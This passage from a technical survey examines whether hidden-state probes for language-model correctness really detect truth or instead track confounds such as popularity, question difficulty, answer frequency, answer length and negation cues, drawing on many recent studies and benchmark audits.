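After the second push, the model wrote fluent biographies of people it had no information about. Pushes of equal size in random directions produced no refusals and ruined the text. The experiment covered one model and 42 athletes per group, and Brzezinka estimated the direction from the same athletes. The experiment also changed the hidden states at every token, so it shows that the direction can control refusal, but not that it normally does.

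### Popular wrong answers

All sampled answers to a question have the same subject, so familiarity with the subject can't affect the choice among them. But the answers may differ in popularity, as when one names a major city and another a small town, and this difference can make the choice better or worse.

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-32B, to name the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured an entity's popularity by how many language versions of Wikipedia had a page on it. The wrong answer was more popular than the correct one in roughly 40 to 70 percent of GPT-3.5's errors, depending on the dataset.

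The lower end of that range is no evidence that models favour popular answers. If wrong answers were picked at random from the same pool as true ones, about half would be more popular than the true answer. The share would be even higher if models failed mostly on questions with obscure true answers, as they did here. The median popularity of the answers to the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong is more informative.

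| | Films | Songs | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5's answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |

GPT-3.5 strongly favored popular wrong answers only on questions about birthplaces. It was least accurate on these and often gave one of a few well-known cities, so the number of distinct cities in its wrong answers was only 13 percent of the number of errors. When it got a film's director wrong, it typically named someone far less popular than the true director.

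For films and songs, models tended to be more confident in a wrong answer when more Wikipedia articles mentioned it together with the subject. Among GPT-3.5's errors, the rank correlation between this article count and output probability, with the popularity of the subject and the answer held constant, was 0.50 for films, 0.66 for songs and 0.04 for birthplaces. For the five open-weight models, the correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.27 for films and from 0.14 to 0.46 for songs.

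Adding the count to output probability also improved predictions of correctness, raising the average AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. If hidden states carry similar information, a probe could predict correctness better than output probability partly by estimating how often two names occur together. That would be only partly a bias, because a film's Wikipedia article normally names its director, so counting the articles that mention both is to some extent looking up the fact.

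### Training frequency and fame

Ni and colleagues reported correlations and had no access to the models' training data. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) changed the training frequency directly. They invented 50 pairs of people, with each pair sharing four facts and differing in a fifth. They continued training the last four layers of three models on these facts, varying how much more often one shared fact appeared with one person than with the other. Then they measured how much each model's preference between the two people depended on which facts the prompt mentioned.

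The preference shifted towards the more frequent association in all three models. From the lowest to the highest imbalance, the shift in log probability per token rose from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5, from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral-3, and from almost nothing to 0.06 in Llama-3.2. So frequency can cause the preference, but the size of the effect varies almost tenfold between models.

One of Tong and colleagues' examples describes a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. Asked to choose between Eric Clapton, who was associated with that group, and Rod Stewart, who was not, the model chose Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the training text ties the label's name more strongly to Clapton, and that this association outweighed the fact that excluded him.

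Strong associations of this kind don't indicate that an answer is wrong. In a test about real scientists, Tong and colleagues asked the model to describe two candidates who shared an attribute. The model mentioned the attribute more often for one candidate than for the other, and the gap was 34 percentage points on questions it had answered wrongly and 32 points on those it had answered correctly. A probe that read only the strength of such associations would give both groups similar scores.

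A simple preference for famous names doesn't explain these errors either. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both people and a final fact that rules one out. They tested four commercial models, each at two levels of reasoning, and measured fame by the page views, length and external links of a scientist's Wikipedia page. In all eight settings, the models erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. The table shows three of these settings.

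| Model | Errors when the wrong candidate is more famous | Errors otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 34.7% | 41.3% |

The design of the questions probably contributes to this. A model can exclude the wrong candidate only if it has learned the relevant fact about that person, and it has probably learned more about famous people. By contrast, the questions about basketball players gave the model no candidates to compare, and it usually hadn't learned the player's birthplace, so it could use little besides popularity.

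Missing knowledge only partly explains these errors. In 61 percent of the cases that Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low reasoning got wrong, it had earlier answered separate questions about both candidates correctly. Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to specific associations, for example between a person and an award, which a general fame score doesn't capture.

### Matching answers by popularity

To find out how much of a probe's performance comes from popularity, researchers can compare right and wrong answers whose subjects are about equally popular. They can sort the questions into narrow bands of page views and compute the AUROC within each band, or pair each right answer with a wrong one from the same band. With fewer data, they can fit a regression:

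log odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + β₂ × log(page views + 1) + a constant for each category

If β₁ stays clearly above zero, the probe score predicts correctness beyond what page views and category predict.

In Brzezinka's test of the familiarity probe, the probe's score still predicted errors by Bielik-11B (p = 0.013) and Qwen3-14B (p < 0.001) after controlling for page views and category, although Qwen3-14B was mostly right about only 7 of 240 real entities. It is less clear that the score is more useful than page views in practice. Brzezinka reports that the probe was better than popularity at choosing which questions Bielik-11B should skip, but the quoted figures favor popularity (0.606, against 0.662 for the probe, on an error measure where lower is better).

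The regression result also shows a weakness in the control, because the familiarity probe passed despite being trained only on real and invented names, without correctness labels. Page views are a rough measure of exposure, since they count what people read today rather than what was in the model's training data, and the probe score may capture some of what they miss. A correctness probe could therefore pass the same test while tracking only familiarity. A stricter control would match answers by the score of a separate familiarity probe trained on other names.

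Existing results suggest that a probe loses much, but not all, of its advantage when popularity can't help. In Cheang and colleagues' data, page views couldn't separate associated hallucinations from right answers, so the two groups had roughly the same popularity on average. The probe still beat chance there, but by much less than on unassociated hallucinations, where popularity could help. Hu and colleagues paired the scientists in their questions by the similarity of their biographies, not by fame. On those questions, three detectors that read the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.66.

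For a probe that chooses among several samples, the matching has to be done on the answers. Matching on how often the subject and answer occur together could remove too much, since a player's name and birthplace appear together partly because he was born there. Matching only on the answer's popularity avoids this problem, because Chicago is equally popular whether or not the player comes from there.

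## Question difficulty and answer frequency among samples

A question's difficulty, like the fame of its subject, is the same for every answer sampled for that question. A probe that recognises only difficulty can therefore have a high pooled AUROC, as in the earlier example with one easy and one hard question, but it does no better than chance at choosing among the samples for a single question.

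A probe may instead respond to how readily the model produces an answer. This differs between samples, so the probe's scores can be used to select an answer, but the selected answer is the same one majority voting would give.

Question difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. If a model's success rates on different questions range evenly from 0 to 1, a score equal to each question's success rate has a pooled AUROC of 0.83. Bulut notes that no score based only on the question can do better if the samples are independent.

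### Three probes and 32 samples

Suppose a model answers one question 32 times, giving the same wrong answer 24 times and the right answer 8 times. The table shows three imaginary probes, each responding to only one thing.

| What the probe responds to | Score of the 24 wrong samples | Score of the 8 right samples | What it returns | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the question | 0.25 | 0.25 | A random sample, right one time in four | 0.5 |
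| How readily the model gives the answer | 0.75 | 0.25 | The wrong answer | 0 |
| Truth of the answer | 0 | 1 | The right answer | 1 |

The difficulty probe's score of 0.25 equals the model's success rate on this question. The readiness probe does worse than chance because it always picks the wrong answer that most samples give.

Any score that rises with the model's likelihood of giving an answer will put the same answer on top as majority voting, because the share of samples that give an answer estimates that likelihood. The two can differ only when the vote is so close that chance in the sampling decides it. A probe that tracks model belief would behave the same way, since the answer a model favours is usually its most frequent one. Training on correctness labels can easily produce such a probe, because a model's frequent answers are right more often than its rare ones.

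If the model had given the right answer 24 times and the wrong one 8 times, the probes for readiness and truth would both have returned the right answer. The two probes can differ only on questions where the majority answer is wrong and at least one sample is right.

Real probes are noisier. Suppose a probe has a within-question AUROC of 0.65, so right answers tend to score slightly higher than wrong ones, and each sample's score varies independently according to a normal distribution. From the 32 samples above, this probe would return a right answer about 51 percent of the time, while majority voting would always fail. With 24 right samples and 8 wrong ones, the probe would succeed about 91 percent of the time, while majority voting would always succeed. The two methods could therefore have the same overall accuracy but fail on different questions, so matching majority voting's accuracy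 is consistent with tracking answer frequency but doesn't prove that a probe does so.

Bulut also warns against building a difficulty baseline that scores each sample by the success rate of the other samples for the same question, even though this is meant to keep the sample's own label from leaking into its score. In the example, 7 of the other 31 samples are right when the scored sample is right, and 8 of the other 31 are right when it is wrong. Every wrong sample therefore scores above every right one, and the within-question AUROC is 0 when it should be 0.5.

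### A calibrated probe that ties with majority voting

Xi and colleagues tested how well a real probe chooses. They trained their Qwen3-14B probe on samples from about 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and trained a second probe the same way for Mistral's reasoning model Ministral-3-8B. They tested both on 1,000 new questions from each of four datasets, with ten samples per question. The datasets were TriviaQA; EntityQuestions, which asks simple questions about named entities; NQ-open, a version of Natural Questions; and SimpleQA, a set of short questions so hard that Qwen3-14B answered only about 7 percent correctly.

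The probes were better calibrated than the models' stated confidence, with an expected calibration error 5 to 38 times lower. On EntityQuestions with Qwen3-14B, for example, the error was 0.014 for the probe and 0.529 for stated confidence, although the probe was trained only on TriviaQA.

Choosing among answers is a separate problem. The table gives AUROCs. The within-question figures include only mixed questions, where the model produced both right and wrong samples.

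| Model and dataset | Mixed questions | Probe, pooled | Probe, within questions | Answer frequency, within questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 266 | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 |
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 234 | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-open | 361 | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 |
| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA | 158 | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-14B, all four | 1,019 | – | 0.650 | 0.637 |
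| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | 302 | 0.919 | 0.723 | 0.773 |
| Ministral-3-8B, EntityQuestions | 175 | 0.902 | 0.672 | 0.704 |
| Ministral-3-8B, NQ-open | 362 | 0.816 | 0.587 | 0.630 |
| Ministral-3-8B, SimpleQA | 173 | 0.628 | 0.555 | 0.533 |
| Ministral-3-8B, all four | 1,012 | – | 0.637 | 0.669 |

Among answers to the same question, the probes do clearly better than chance but no better overall than answer frequency. The probe leads on three of the four datasets with Qwen3-14B and on only one with Ministral-3-8B. Stated confidence does worse than both overall, scoring 0.596 with Qwen3-14B and 0.544 with Ministral-3-8B.

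A probe could reach the pooled AUROC of 0.948 from differences between questions alone. On 734 of the 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Qwen3-14B's ten samples were either all right or all wrong. A score that only sorted questions into "always right", "mixed" and "always wrong" would give every answer to a question the same score and still reach a pooled AUROC of about 0.96, although no real probe is given these categories in advance.

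Measures of output certainty show the same gap. Zhou and colleagues tested the logit gap, which is the difference between the model's two highest next-token scores before the model converts them into probabilities. It had an AUROC of 0.583 for pairs of answers to the same question and 0.801 for pairs from different questions. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, because on average 99 percent of the pairs came from different questions.

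Xi and colleagues then drew 32 samples per question and compared three ways of counting success. "Best possible" counts a question as solved if any of the 32 samples is right. The figures are for Qwen3-14B.

| Dataset | Highest probe score | Majority voting | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% |
| NQ-open | 45.8% | 49.2% | 69.5% |

A probe that tracked truth would score close to the last column. On 10.8 percent of the TriviaQA questions, the samples included a right answer but the vote went to a wrong one. A probe can beat the vote only on such questions, but the probe's net gain over the vote was only 0.7 percentage points. On NQ-open, 20.3 percent of the questions were like this, yet the probe solved 3.4 percentage points fewer questions than the vote. Across the other six combinations of model and dataset, the two methods differed by at most 1.1 points.

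The best possible accuracy somewhat overstates what the model knows, because some right samples are lucky guesses. Qwen3-14B got at least one of 32 samples right on 24.6 percent of the SimpleQA questions, although its success rate was only about 7 percent.

Selecting with probes from any of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers gave an accuracy between 74.8 and 77.8 percent on TriviaQA, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain the result. The probe reads the last token before the answer, so it can reflect the answer only as far as the reasoning has settled it. This is a more plausible weakness, but Xi and colleagues also tried the answer's own tokens, and the position they chose always scored close to the best one.

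### Where the probe and the vote disagree

The accuracies don't show whether the probe and the vote choose the same answers. To compare the two signals, Xi and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA questions by the gap between the probe's average score and the answer frequency.

On 134 questions, the probe's score was far above the answer frequency. Qwen3-14B was right in 76.6 percent of its samples on these questions. The probe overestimated this accuracy by 7.8 points, and answer frequency underestimated it by 38.1 points. At first sight, the probe seems to identify right answers that the model rarely gives.

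The wording of the answers probably explains much of the difference. The average frequency on these questions was about 0.385. An answer that makes up a share q of the samples adds at least q × q to a question's average frequency, so if all right samples had counted as the same answer, the average could not have been below 0.766², or about 0.59. Differently worded versions of the right answer must therefore have been counted as different answers, which splits the vote. Majority voting might beat the probe if answers were grouped by meaning.

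The reverse case is closer to a confident error. On 23 questions, answer frequency was far above the probe's score, but only 63.5 percent of the samples were correct. Answer frequency overestimated accuracy by 21.9 points, and the probe underestimated it by 16.5. The probe therefore doesn't just measure answer frequency, but it was hardly more accurate on these few questions.

Xi and colleagues also ran a more direct test with errors that the model repeats. They asked Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, in four different option orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, a probe trained for this task still gave that answer an average score of 0.67. They conclude that the probe doesn't detect confident misconceptions, but it may detect them weakly. Versions of the model that they fine-tuned in the same experiment got 84 percent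 of the questions right. If the original did about as well, a calibrated probe would average about 0.84 over all answers, so 0.67 would be lower than usual.

Two further results suggest that the score depends mostly on the question. Xi and colleagues tested how well the probe's score predicts a question's success rate in separate samples. With Ministral-3-8B, averaging the score over five samples reduced the typical error only from 0.238 to 0.205. When they instead estimated the success rate by grading samples, the error fell from 0.260 with one sample to 0.115 with five. Averaging cancels errors that vary from sample to sample, so most of the probe's error must be common to all samples for a question.

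The other result comes from a model that Xi and colleagues fine-tuned to state the probe's scores as its own confidence. If confidence measured the truth of an answer, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers to one question could not add up to more than 1. The average total was 1.38, down from 2.29 for the original Qwen3-14B. Incompatible answers can thus both get a high score if the question looks like one the model can answer.

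*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) had already raised doubts about probes on a model's own answers. Servedio and colleagues replaced the artificial sentences of earlier studies with more plausible ones and with true and false statements based on models' answers to questions. In tests on two open models, they only partly confirmed the earlier findings, and generalising to the model-generated statements remained difficult. Xi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that hidden states are only weakly useful for picking the right response from a model's own samples. Orgad and colleagues, and Gekhman and colleagues, report more favourable cases, in which probes identified right answers that the model rarely sampled.

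### An early claim to have excluded difficulty

Researchers recognised the problem of question difficulty before these comparisons. In *FACTCHECKMATE*, Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks to predict whether a model would answer a question wrongly, using the model's hidden states as it processed the question. Across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the predictions were more than 70 percent accurate in most tests, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

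Alnuhait and colleagues asked whether their classifier merely recognised difficult questions. To test this, they trained a classifier on the word embeddings of Llama-2-7B, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer processes them. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, this classifier was 52.3 percent accurate, while the one trained on hidden states reached 72.9 percent. From this one experiment, they concluded that question difficulty did not contribute to the result.

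The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. It shows that the classifiers couldn't detect difficulty from the embeddings, but each embedding represents a single token without its context. The classifiers combined a question's vectors by taking the average, the maximum or the last one, which loses most of what the words mean together. A medical question's difficulty usually depends on how its words combine, and the layers after the embeddings compute those combinations, so hidden states can carry information about difficulty that embeddings lack. The experiment also used only one model and one dataset, which is a narrow basis for a claim about all the classifiers.

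A stronger control would use another model's hidden states for the same questions, as Ji and colleagues did when they predicted Llama 2's errors from Mistral-7B. The *FACTCHECKMATE* classifier uses only the question, so it couldn't choose among sampled answers even if it detected something other than difficulty.

### Hard tasks and failing agents

The same confusion affects attempts to predict when agents will fail. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, for example by editing files and running code. Predicting failure early would let the user stop a failing run and save computing time.

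In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) scored each of 80,036 programming runs by how often the same model had failed at the same task in its other runs. This score predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.945, although it used nothing from the run being scored. For the within-task comparison, they avoided the problem Bulut describes by using the task's overall failure rate, which gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

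They then trained linear probes on the hidden states of two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each of which had attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times. The probes read the last token after one, three, five or ten of the agent's turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. With Laguna, the test had enough data to detect an AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, so it rules out a strong early signal but not a weak one.

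The hidden states did carry other information, which let probes identify the software project almost perfectly and estimate the length of the run very accurately. Project and run length can both help predict which tasks are hard. On Laguna's runs, a baseline that used only three measures of length beat the best probe in pooled AUROC at every point, by 0.029 to 0.093. Within tasks, the baseline scored between 0.502 and 0.503. The method could find a signal, since a probe reached an AUROC of 1 when the researchers added a feature that encoded the outcome.

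The outcome of an individual run becomes easier to predict as the run goes on. Among programming runs that lasted at least ten turns, predictors based on the visible record of the run improved from a within-task AUROC of 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Failures of weaker models were also easier to predict. Across 17 models, AUROC ranged from 0.832 for the weakest to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These predictors didn't read hidden states, so the results may not carry over to probes. But Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Bulut's work on reasoning. Bulut's main probe was near chance within problems, but a later analysis that removed differences between problems found a modest signal towards the end of the reasoning.

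A score that tracks difficulty can still help decide which tasks to attempt. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed the Qwen agent's recorded runs with a budget of 2 million tokens, a policy that favoured tasks with high odds of success solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 for working through all tasks in rotation. The odds came partly from the other model's record, which shows how much of a task's difficulty is common to both models.

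Comparing samples for the same question doesn't remove every confound if the samples come from different models. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) compared coding agents that worked on the same software issues. Within issues, model identity alone reached an AUROC of 0.72, while predictors that read the run reached 0.60 to 0.61. Across issues, a difficulty score reached 0.92 and the predictors 0.62 to 0.63. Adding the predictors' scores to difficulty and model identity did not meaningfully change pooled AUROC in any of 18 configurations. A probe that chooses among answers from several models could similarly succeed by identifying which answers came from the better model.

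### A probe that separates answers to the same question

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a 2026 preprint by independent researcher Jan Kirin, gives evidence that a probe can detect more than difficulty. The main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is looped, meaning it passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. It answered logic puzzles by judging from a few facts and rules whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In one puzzle, it isn't raining, and it rains if the valve isn't closed, so the statement "the valve is closed" is true.

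Kirin's probe reads the hidden states up to the 48th token of the model's reasoning, and only for samples that contain no answer by then. This restriction matters because models often give their conclusion well before the final answer line. In one set of puzzles, 56 percent of the responses contained the correct conclusion before that line, so a probe reading that far may only be checking a finished answer.

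On the first 599 puzzles, the probe predicted correctness with a pooled AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the generated tokens. Difficulty explained much of this lead. Kirin generated 1,164 more puzzles and gave the baseline six facts about each, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. One of the six was the correct option, which nobody would know for a new question.

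| Information used | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities and facts about the puzzle | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

Hidden states thus add only 0.053 (95 percent interval −0.006 to 0.109). Even this result depends on the arbitrary order in which the software breaks ties when it divides the questions for training. The interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random orders.

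The evidence is stronger when comparing answers to the same question. Kirin paired right and wrong answers to the same puzzle and counted how often the probe scored the right one higher. For held-out answers to the new puzzles, the probe did so in 74 percent of 73 pairs, compared with 52 percent for the baseline. Difficulty can't explain this result, because it is identical for both answers in a pair. The table compares this result with other versions of the test.

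| Model and task | Pairs | Right answer scores higher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-RLTT, logic, held-out puzzles | 73 | 74% | 64–83% |
| Ouro-RLTT, logic, all puzzles | 237 | 71% | 65–77% |
| Ouro-RLTT, school mathematics | 253 | 53% | 45–61% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, logic | 102 | 57% | 46–67% |

So far, the signal has appeared clearly in only one model and on one kind of puzzle. The intervals in the last two rows include chance but are also consistent with a real effect. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking is a closely related model, but many of its samples contained little reasoning at the point where the probe read them.

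The probe's preference for right answers may also reflect how quickly the model reaches a conclusion. In 185 of the 237 logic pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion before the right one. The probe preferred the right answer in 76 percent of these pairs, but in the other 52 pairs it did so only 52 percent of the time. It may therefore detect rushed reasoning, which often precedes a mistake on these puzzles, and nothing about whether the answer is true.

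The visible text contains much of the same information. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, given the same tokens, scored the right answer higher in 75 percent of the 73 held-out pairs. So the probe's 74 percent is evidence of a signal about the individual answer, but it does not show that the signal is available only in the hidden states.

Kirin also used probes on complete answers to choose among four samples. On 39 puzzles with both right and wrong samples, the probe chose correctly 34 times, compared with an expected 23 for a random choice. A selector that used only surface features, such as length and the presence of a final answer line, chose correctly 35 times. Most groups contained a sample with no readable answer, and in 26 of them avoiding that sample guaranteed a right choice. On the 32 puzzles mentioned earlier, every sample gave a readable answer. The probe chose correctly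 on 27 of these and the surface selector on 24, compared with an expected 20.7 for a random choice. The interval for the probe's lead over the surface selector runs from −6 to 25 percentage points.

Once all four samples are complete, their agreement can also be used. Kirin tested whether the early probe helps decide which answers to withhold. The baseline included this agreement, along with length, token probabilities and facts about the question. Adding the probe to the baseline made no measurable difference on the logic puzzles or on school mathematics.

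The probe does, however, capture something beyond agreement. Among logic answers that matched every other readable answer to the same puzzle, it still separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69. Such errors are rare (36 among 1,855 answers), and majority voting can't catch them. But when all answers to a puzzle agree, they are either all right or all wrong, so every comparison behind the AUROC involves two different puzzles. Differences in puzzle difficulty could therefore explain the result.

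## Length, wording and format as shortcuts

Length and wording, unlike difficulty, can differ between sampled answers to the same question, so they can affect which answer a probe picks. In Kirin's reranking test, a selector that used only surface features did almost as well as the probe.

### How a text feature becomes a shortcut

A surface feature is anything a program can measure from the text alone, such as length, negation, hedging or layout. It can become a shortcut if it differs between right and wrong answers in the training data and a probe can easily read it from the hidden states. Length and negation are easy to read. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' probes estimated the length of an agent's run very accurately, and the CCS scores in Levinstein and Herrmann's test mostly tracked whether the word "not" was present.

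Using a shortcut such as length can lower the probe's training loss even when the hidden states also carry a signal about truth. Suppose half the training answers are right and the hidden states contain two independent clues, one about truth and one about length. The truth clue agrees with the label for 80 percent of answers. The length clue agrees with it for 95 percent, because right answers are usually short and wrong ones long. The probe minimises its loss by multiplying the odds from the two clues.

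| Length | Truth clue | Odds that the answer is right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Right | 19 × 4 = 76 | 0.99 |
| Short | Wrong | 19 × ¼ = 4.75 | 0.83 |
| Long | Right | 1/19 × 4 = 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Long | Wrong | 1/19 × ¼ = 0.013 | 0.01 |

This probe scores every short answer above every long one, and it is 95 percent accurate on test data with the same link between length and truth. On answers whose length is unrelated to truth, its accuracy falls to 50 percent and its AUROC to 0.65. The truth clue alone would have given 80 percent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80.

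### Guessing the label without the question

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) measured how well surface features alone predict the labels of common benchmarks. They fitted a logistic regression to six features of the text: whether it opens with a negation, its number of negation words, its share of hedging words, its word count, its average word length, and the variety of its vocabulary. For question-answering benchmarks such as TruthfulQA, they gave the classifier only the answers, without the questions.

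| Dataset | AUROC with six features | AUROC without the most useful group |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 0.973 | 0.544 (without length and word variety) |
| MedHallu | 0.821 | – |
| TruthfulQA | 0.715 | 0.592 (without negation) |
| FEVER | 0.578 | – |
| VitaminC | 0.550 | 0.503 (without length and word variety) |

HaluEval QA pairs correct answers with false ones written by a language model. The false answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, so a classifier can do very well just by labeling short answers as correct. The benchmark HaluBench has the same problem because it takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA. On those examples, the six features reach 0.971.

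In TruthfulQA the main cue is negation. The audit used the benchmark's newer version, which has one right and one wrong answer for each of 790 questions. The word "no" occurs in 195 of the right answers and 49 of the wrong ones, and "nothing" occurs in 61 right answers and no wrong ones. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance is partly legitimate. The questions tend to elicit imitative falsehoods, and the true answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens. But a probe trained on these answers may learn to favour denials in general, including false ones.

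### Pruning a benchmark

To reduce the leak, Namjoo and colleagues wrote a procedure called Audit-Prune, which removes the pairs that contribute most to it. For each pair and each feature f, it calculates the difference d between the right and the wrong answer, in standard deviations. It also calculates the average difference D over the whole dataset and the weight β that the classifier gives the feature. The pair's score is

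b = Σ |β_f| × |d_f|, summed over the features for which d_f and D_f have the same sign

Suppose right answers in the dataset tend to contain more negations and more words than wrong ones. In one pair, the right answer has more negations (d = 1.5) but fewer words (d = −2). If the weight is 0.8 for negation and 0.1 for length, negation contributes 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Length contributes nothing, because the right answer in this pair is shorter, which is the opposite of the dataset's trend.

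The procedure removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats this until the AUROC is at most 0.53. It then goes back through the removed pairs and restores any that don't push the AUROC above the limit. On TruthfulQA it restored 89 pairs and ended with 476. A version that scored all pairs only once, without refitting, never got the AUROC below 0.58.

On the 476 pairs, the six features still do slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.528 (95 percent interval 0.503 to 0.557). That figure covers only the features used for pruning, and other cues may have survived. Pruning also changed the benchmark's mix of topics. It kept 78 of 100 pairs in the "misconceptions" category but only 6 of 22 about superstitions and 3 of 16 about nutrition. Some of the removed pairs probably had a negative answer simply because it was true.

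Namjoo and colleagues then tested whether cleaner data makes better probes. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, write new pairs with the usual cues reversed, so that the true answer is a short, plain assertion and the false one is longer, opens with a negation and contains a hedge. After checking the pairs against sources, they kept 131. One false answer begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". They fitted logistic regressions to the final-layer hidden states of several models, averaged over tokens, and counted how often each regression scored the true answer higher.

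| Model | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on 476 random pairs | Trained on the cleaned 476 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27% | 24% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 33% | 58% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 43% | 40% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59% | 44% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59% | 49% | 57% |

With Llama-3.2-3B, the probe trained on the full benchmark scored the false answer higher in almost three out of four pairs. Some of the false answers are contorted enough to cause errors even in a probe that tracks truth, but all three probes for each model were tested on the same sentences, so the gain from cleaning must come from the training data. The gain was clear for the first three models but not for the two Qwen models. Even after cleaning, the Llama probe scored the true answer higher in fewer than half of the pairs. On 131 other pairs written without regard to surface features, cleaning made no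 clear difference for any of these five models.

### A nearly perfect score on HaluEval

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports some of the highest AUROCs in this literature. The study used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, quantized to 4 bits per parameter to save memory. Instead of writing answers, each model read either a benchmark question with a right or wrong answer, or a true or false claim, and a probe took the hidden state at the last token as input. The table compares the best-layer results with those of the six surface features.

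| Dataset | Aiersilan's probes | Six surface features |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 0.997–0.998 | 0.973 |
| Synthetic facts | 0.998–1.000 | – |
| FEVER | 0.921–0.960 | 0.578 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.925 | 0.715 |

Length could explain nearly all of the result on HaluEval QA, though the probes may not have relied on it. Aiersilan compared the probes with methods based on sampling and attention but not with a length baseline, so the result is poor evidence of a truth signal.

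Another of Aiersilan's findings fits the same explanation. On HaluEval QA, the entropy of the attention in the first layer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.866 and 0.941. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the supplied passage supports the answer. But the first layer has done little to combine words into meanings, so a difference in the text itself is at least as plausible an explanation. Both explanations fit the much weaker signal on the other datasets, which lack supporting passages and have smaller differences in length.

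In the synthetic set, true and false statements differ in a single substantive word, such as Paris or Berlin, so length is of little use to a probe. But Aiersilan lists only 78 underlying facts, enough for 156 items if each fact had one true and one false statement. The set has 400 items, so facts must recur in some form. The split between training and test data balanced the labels but did not prevent the same fact from appearing in both, so a probe could do well by remembering which capital belongs to which country.

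The lower scores on FEVER and TruthfulQA are better evidence, because the six features score far below them. Subtler cues in the wording may still have contributed to these results.

Scores also tend to be lower when models write their own answers, because the right and wrong answers then come from the same model. In *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), Azaria and Mitchell's classifier averaged 0.81 with Llama-3.1-8B across eight question-answering datasets, including HaluEval QA. Aiersilan used a different mix of datasets, so the source of the answers may not be the only reason for the difference in scores.

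### Length as a rival to elaborate detectors

Length remains informative when models write the answers themselves. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from three datasets after seeing five examples. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and the wrong ones tended to be longer. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the datasets. Eigenscore measures how spread out the hidden states of several sampled answers are, and perplexity is high when the model assigns low probability to an answer's tokens.

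| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of several samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between samples | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |

Simple length measures match Eigenscore on both models. On average, the best of them come within about 0.02 of semantic entropy but none beats it, so the claim that they rival or exceed it is a little strong. Eigenscore correlates with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may be largely a computationally heavy way of measuring length. Unlike a correctness probe, these detectors don't learn from labels. Training on labels gives a probe another way to become reliant on length.

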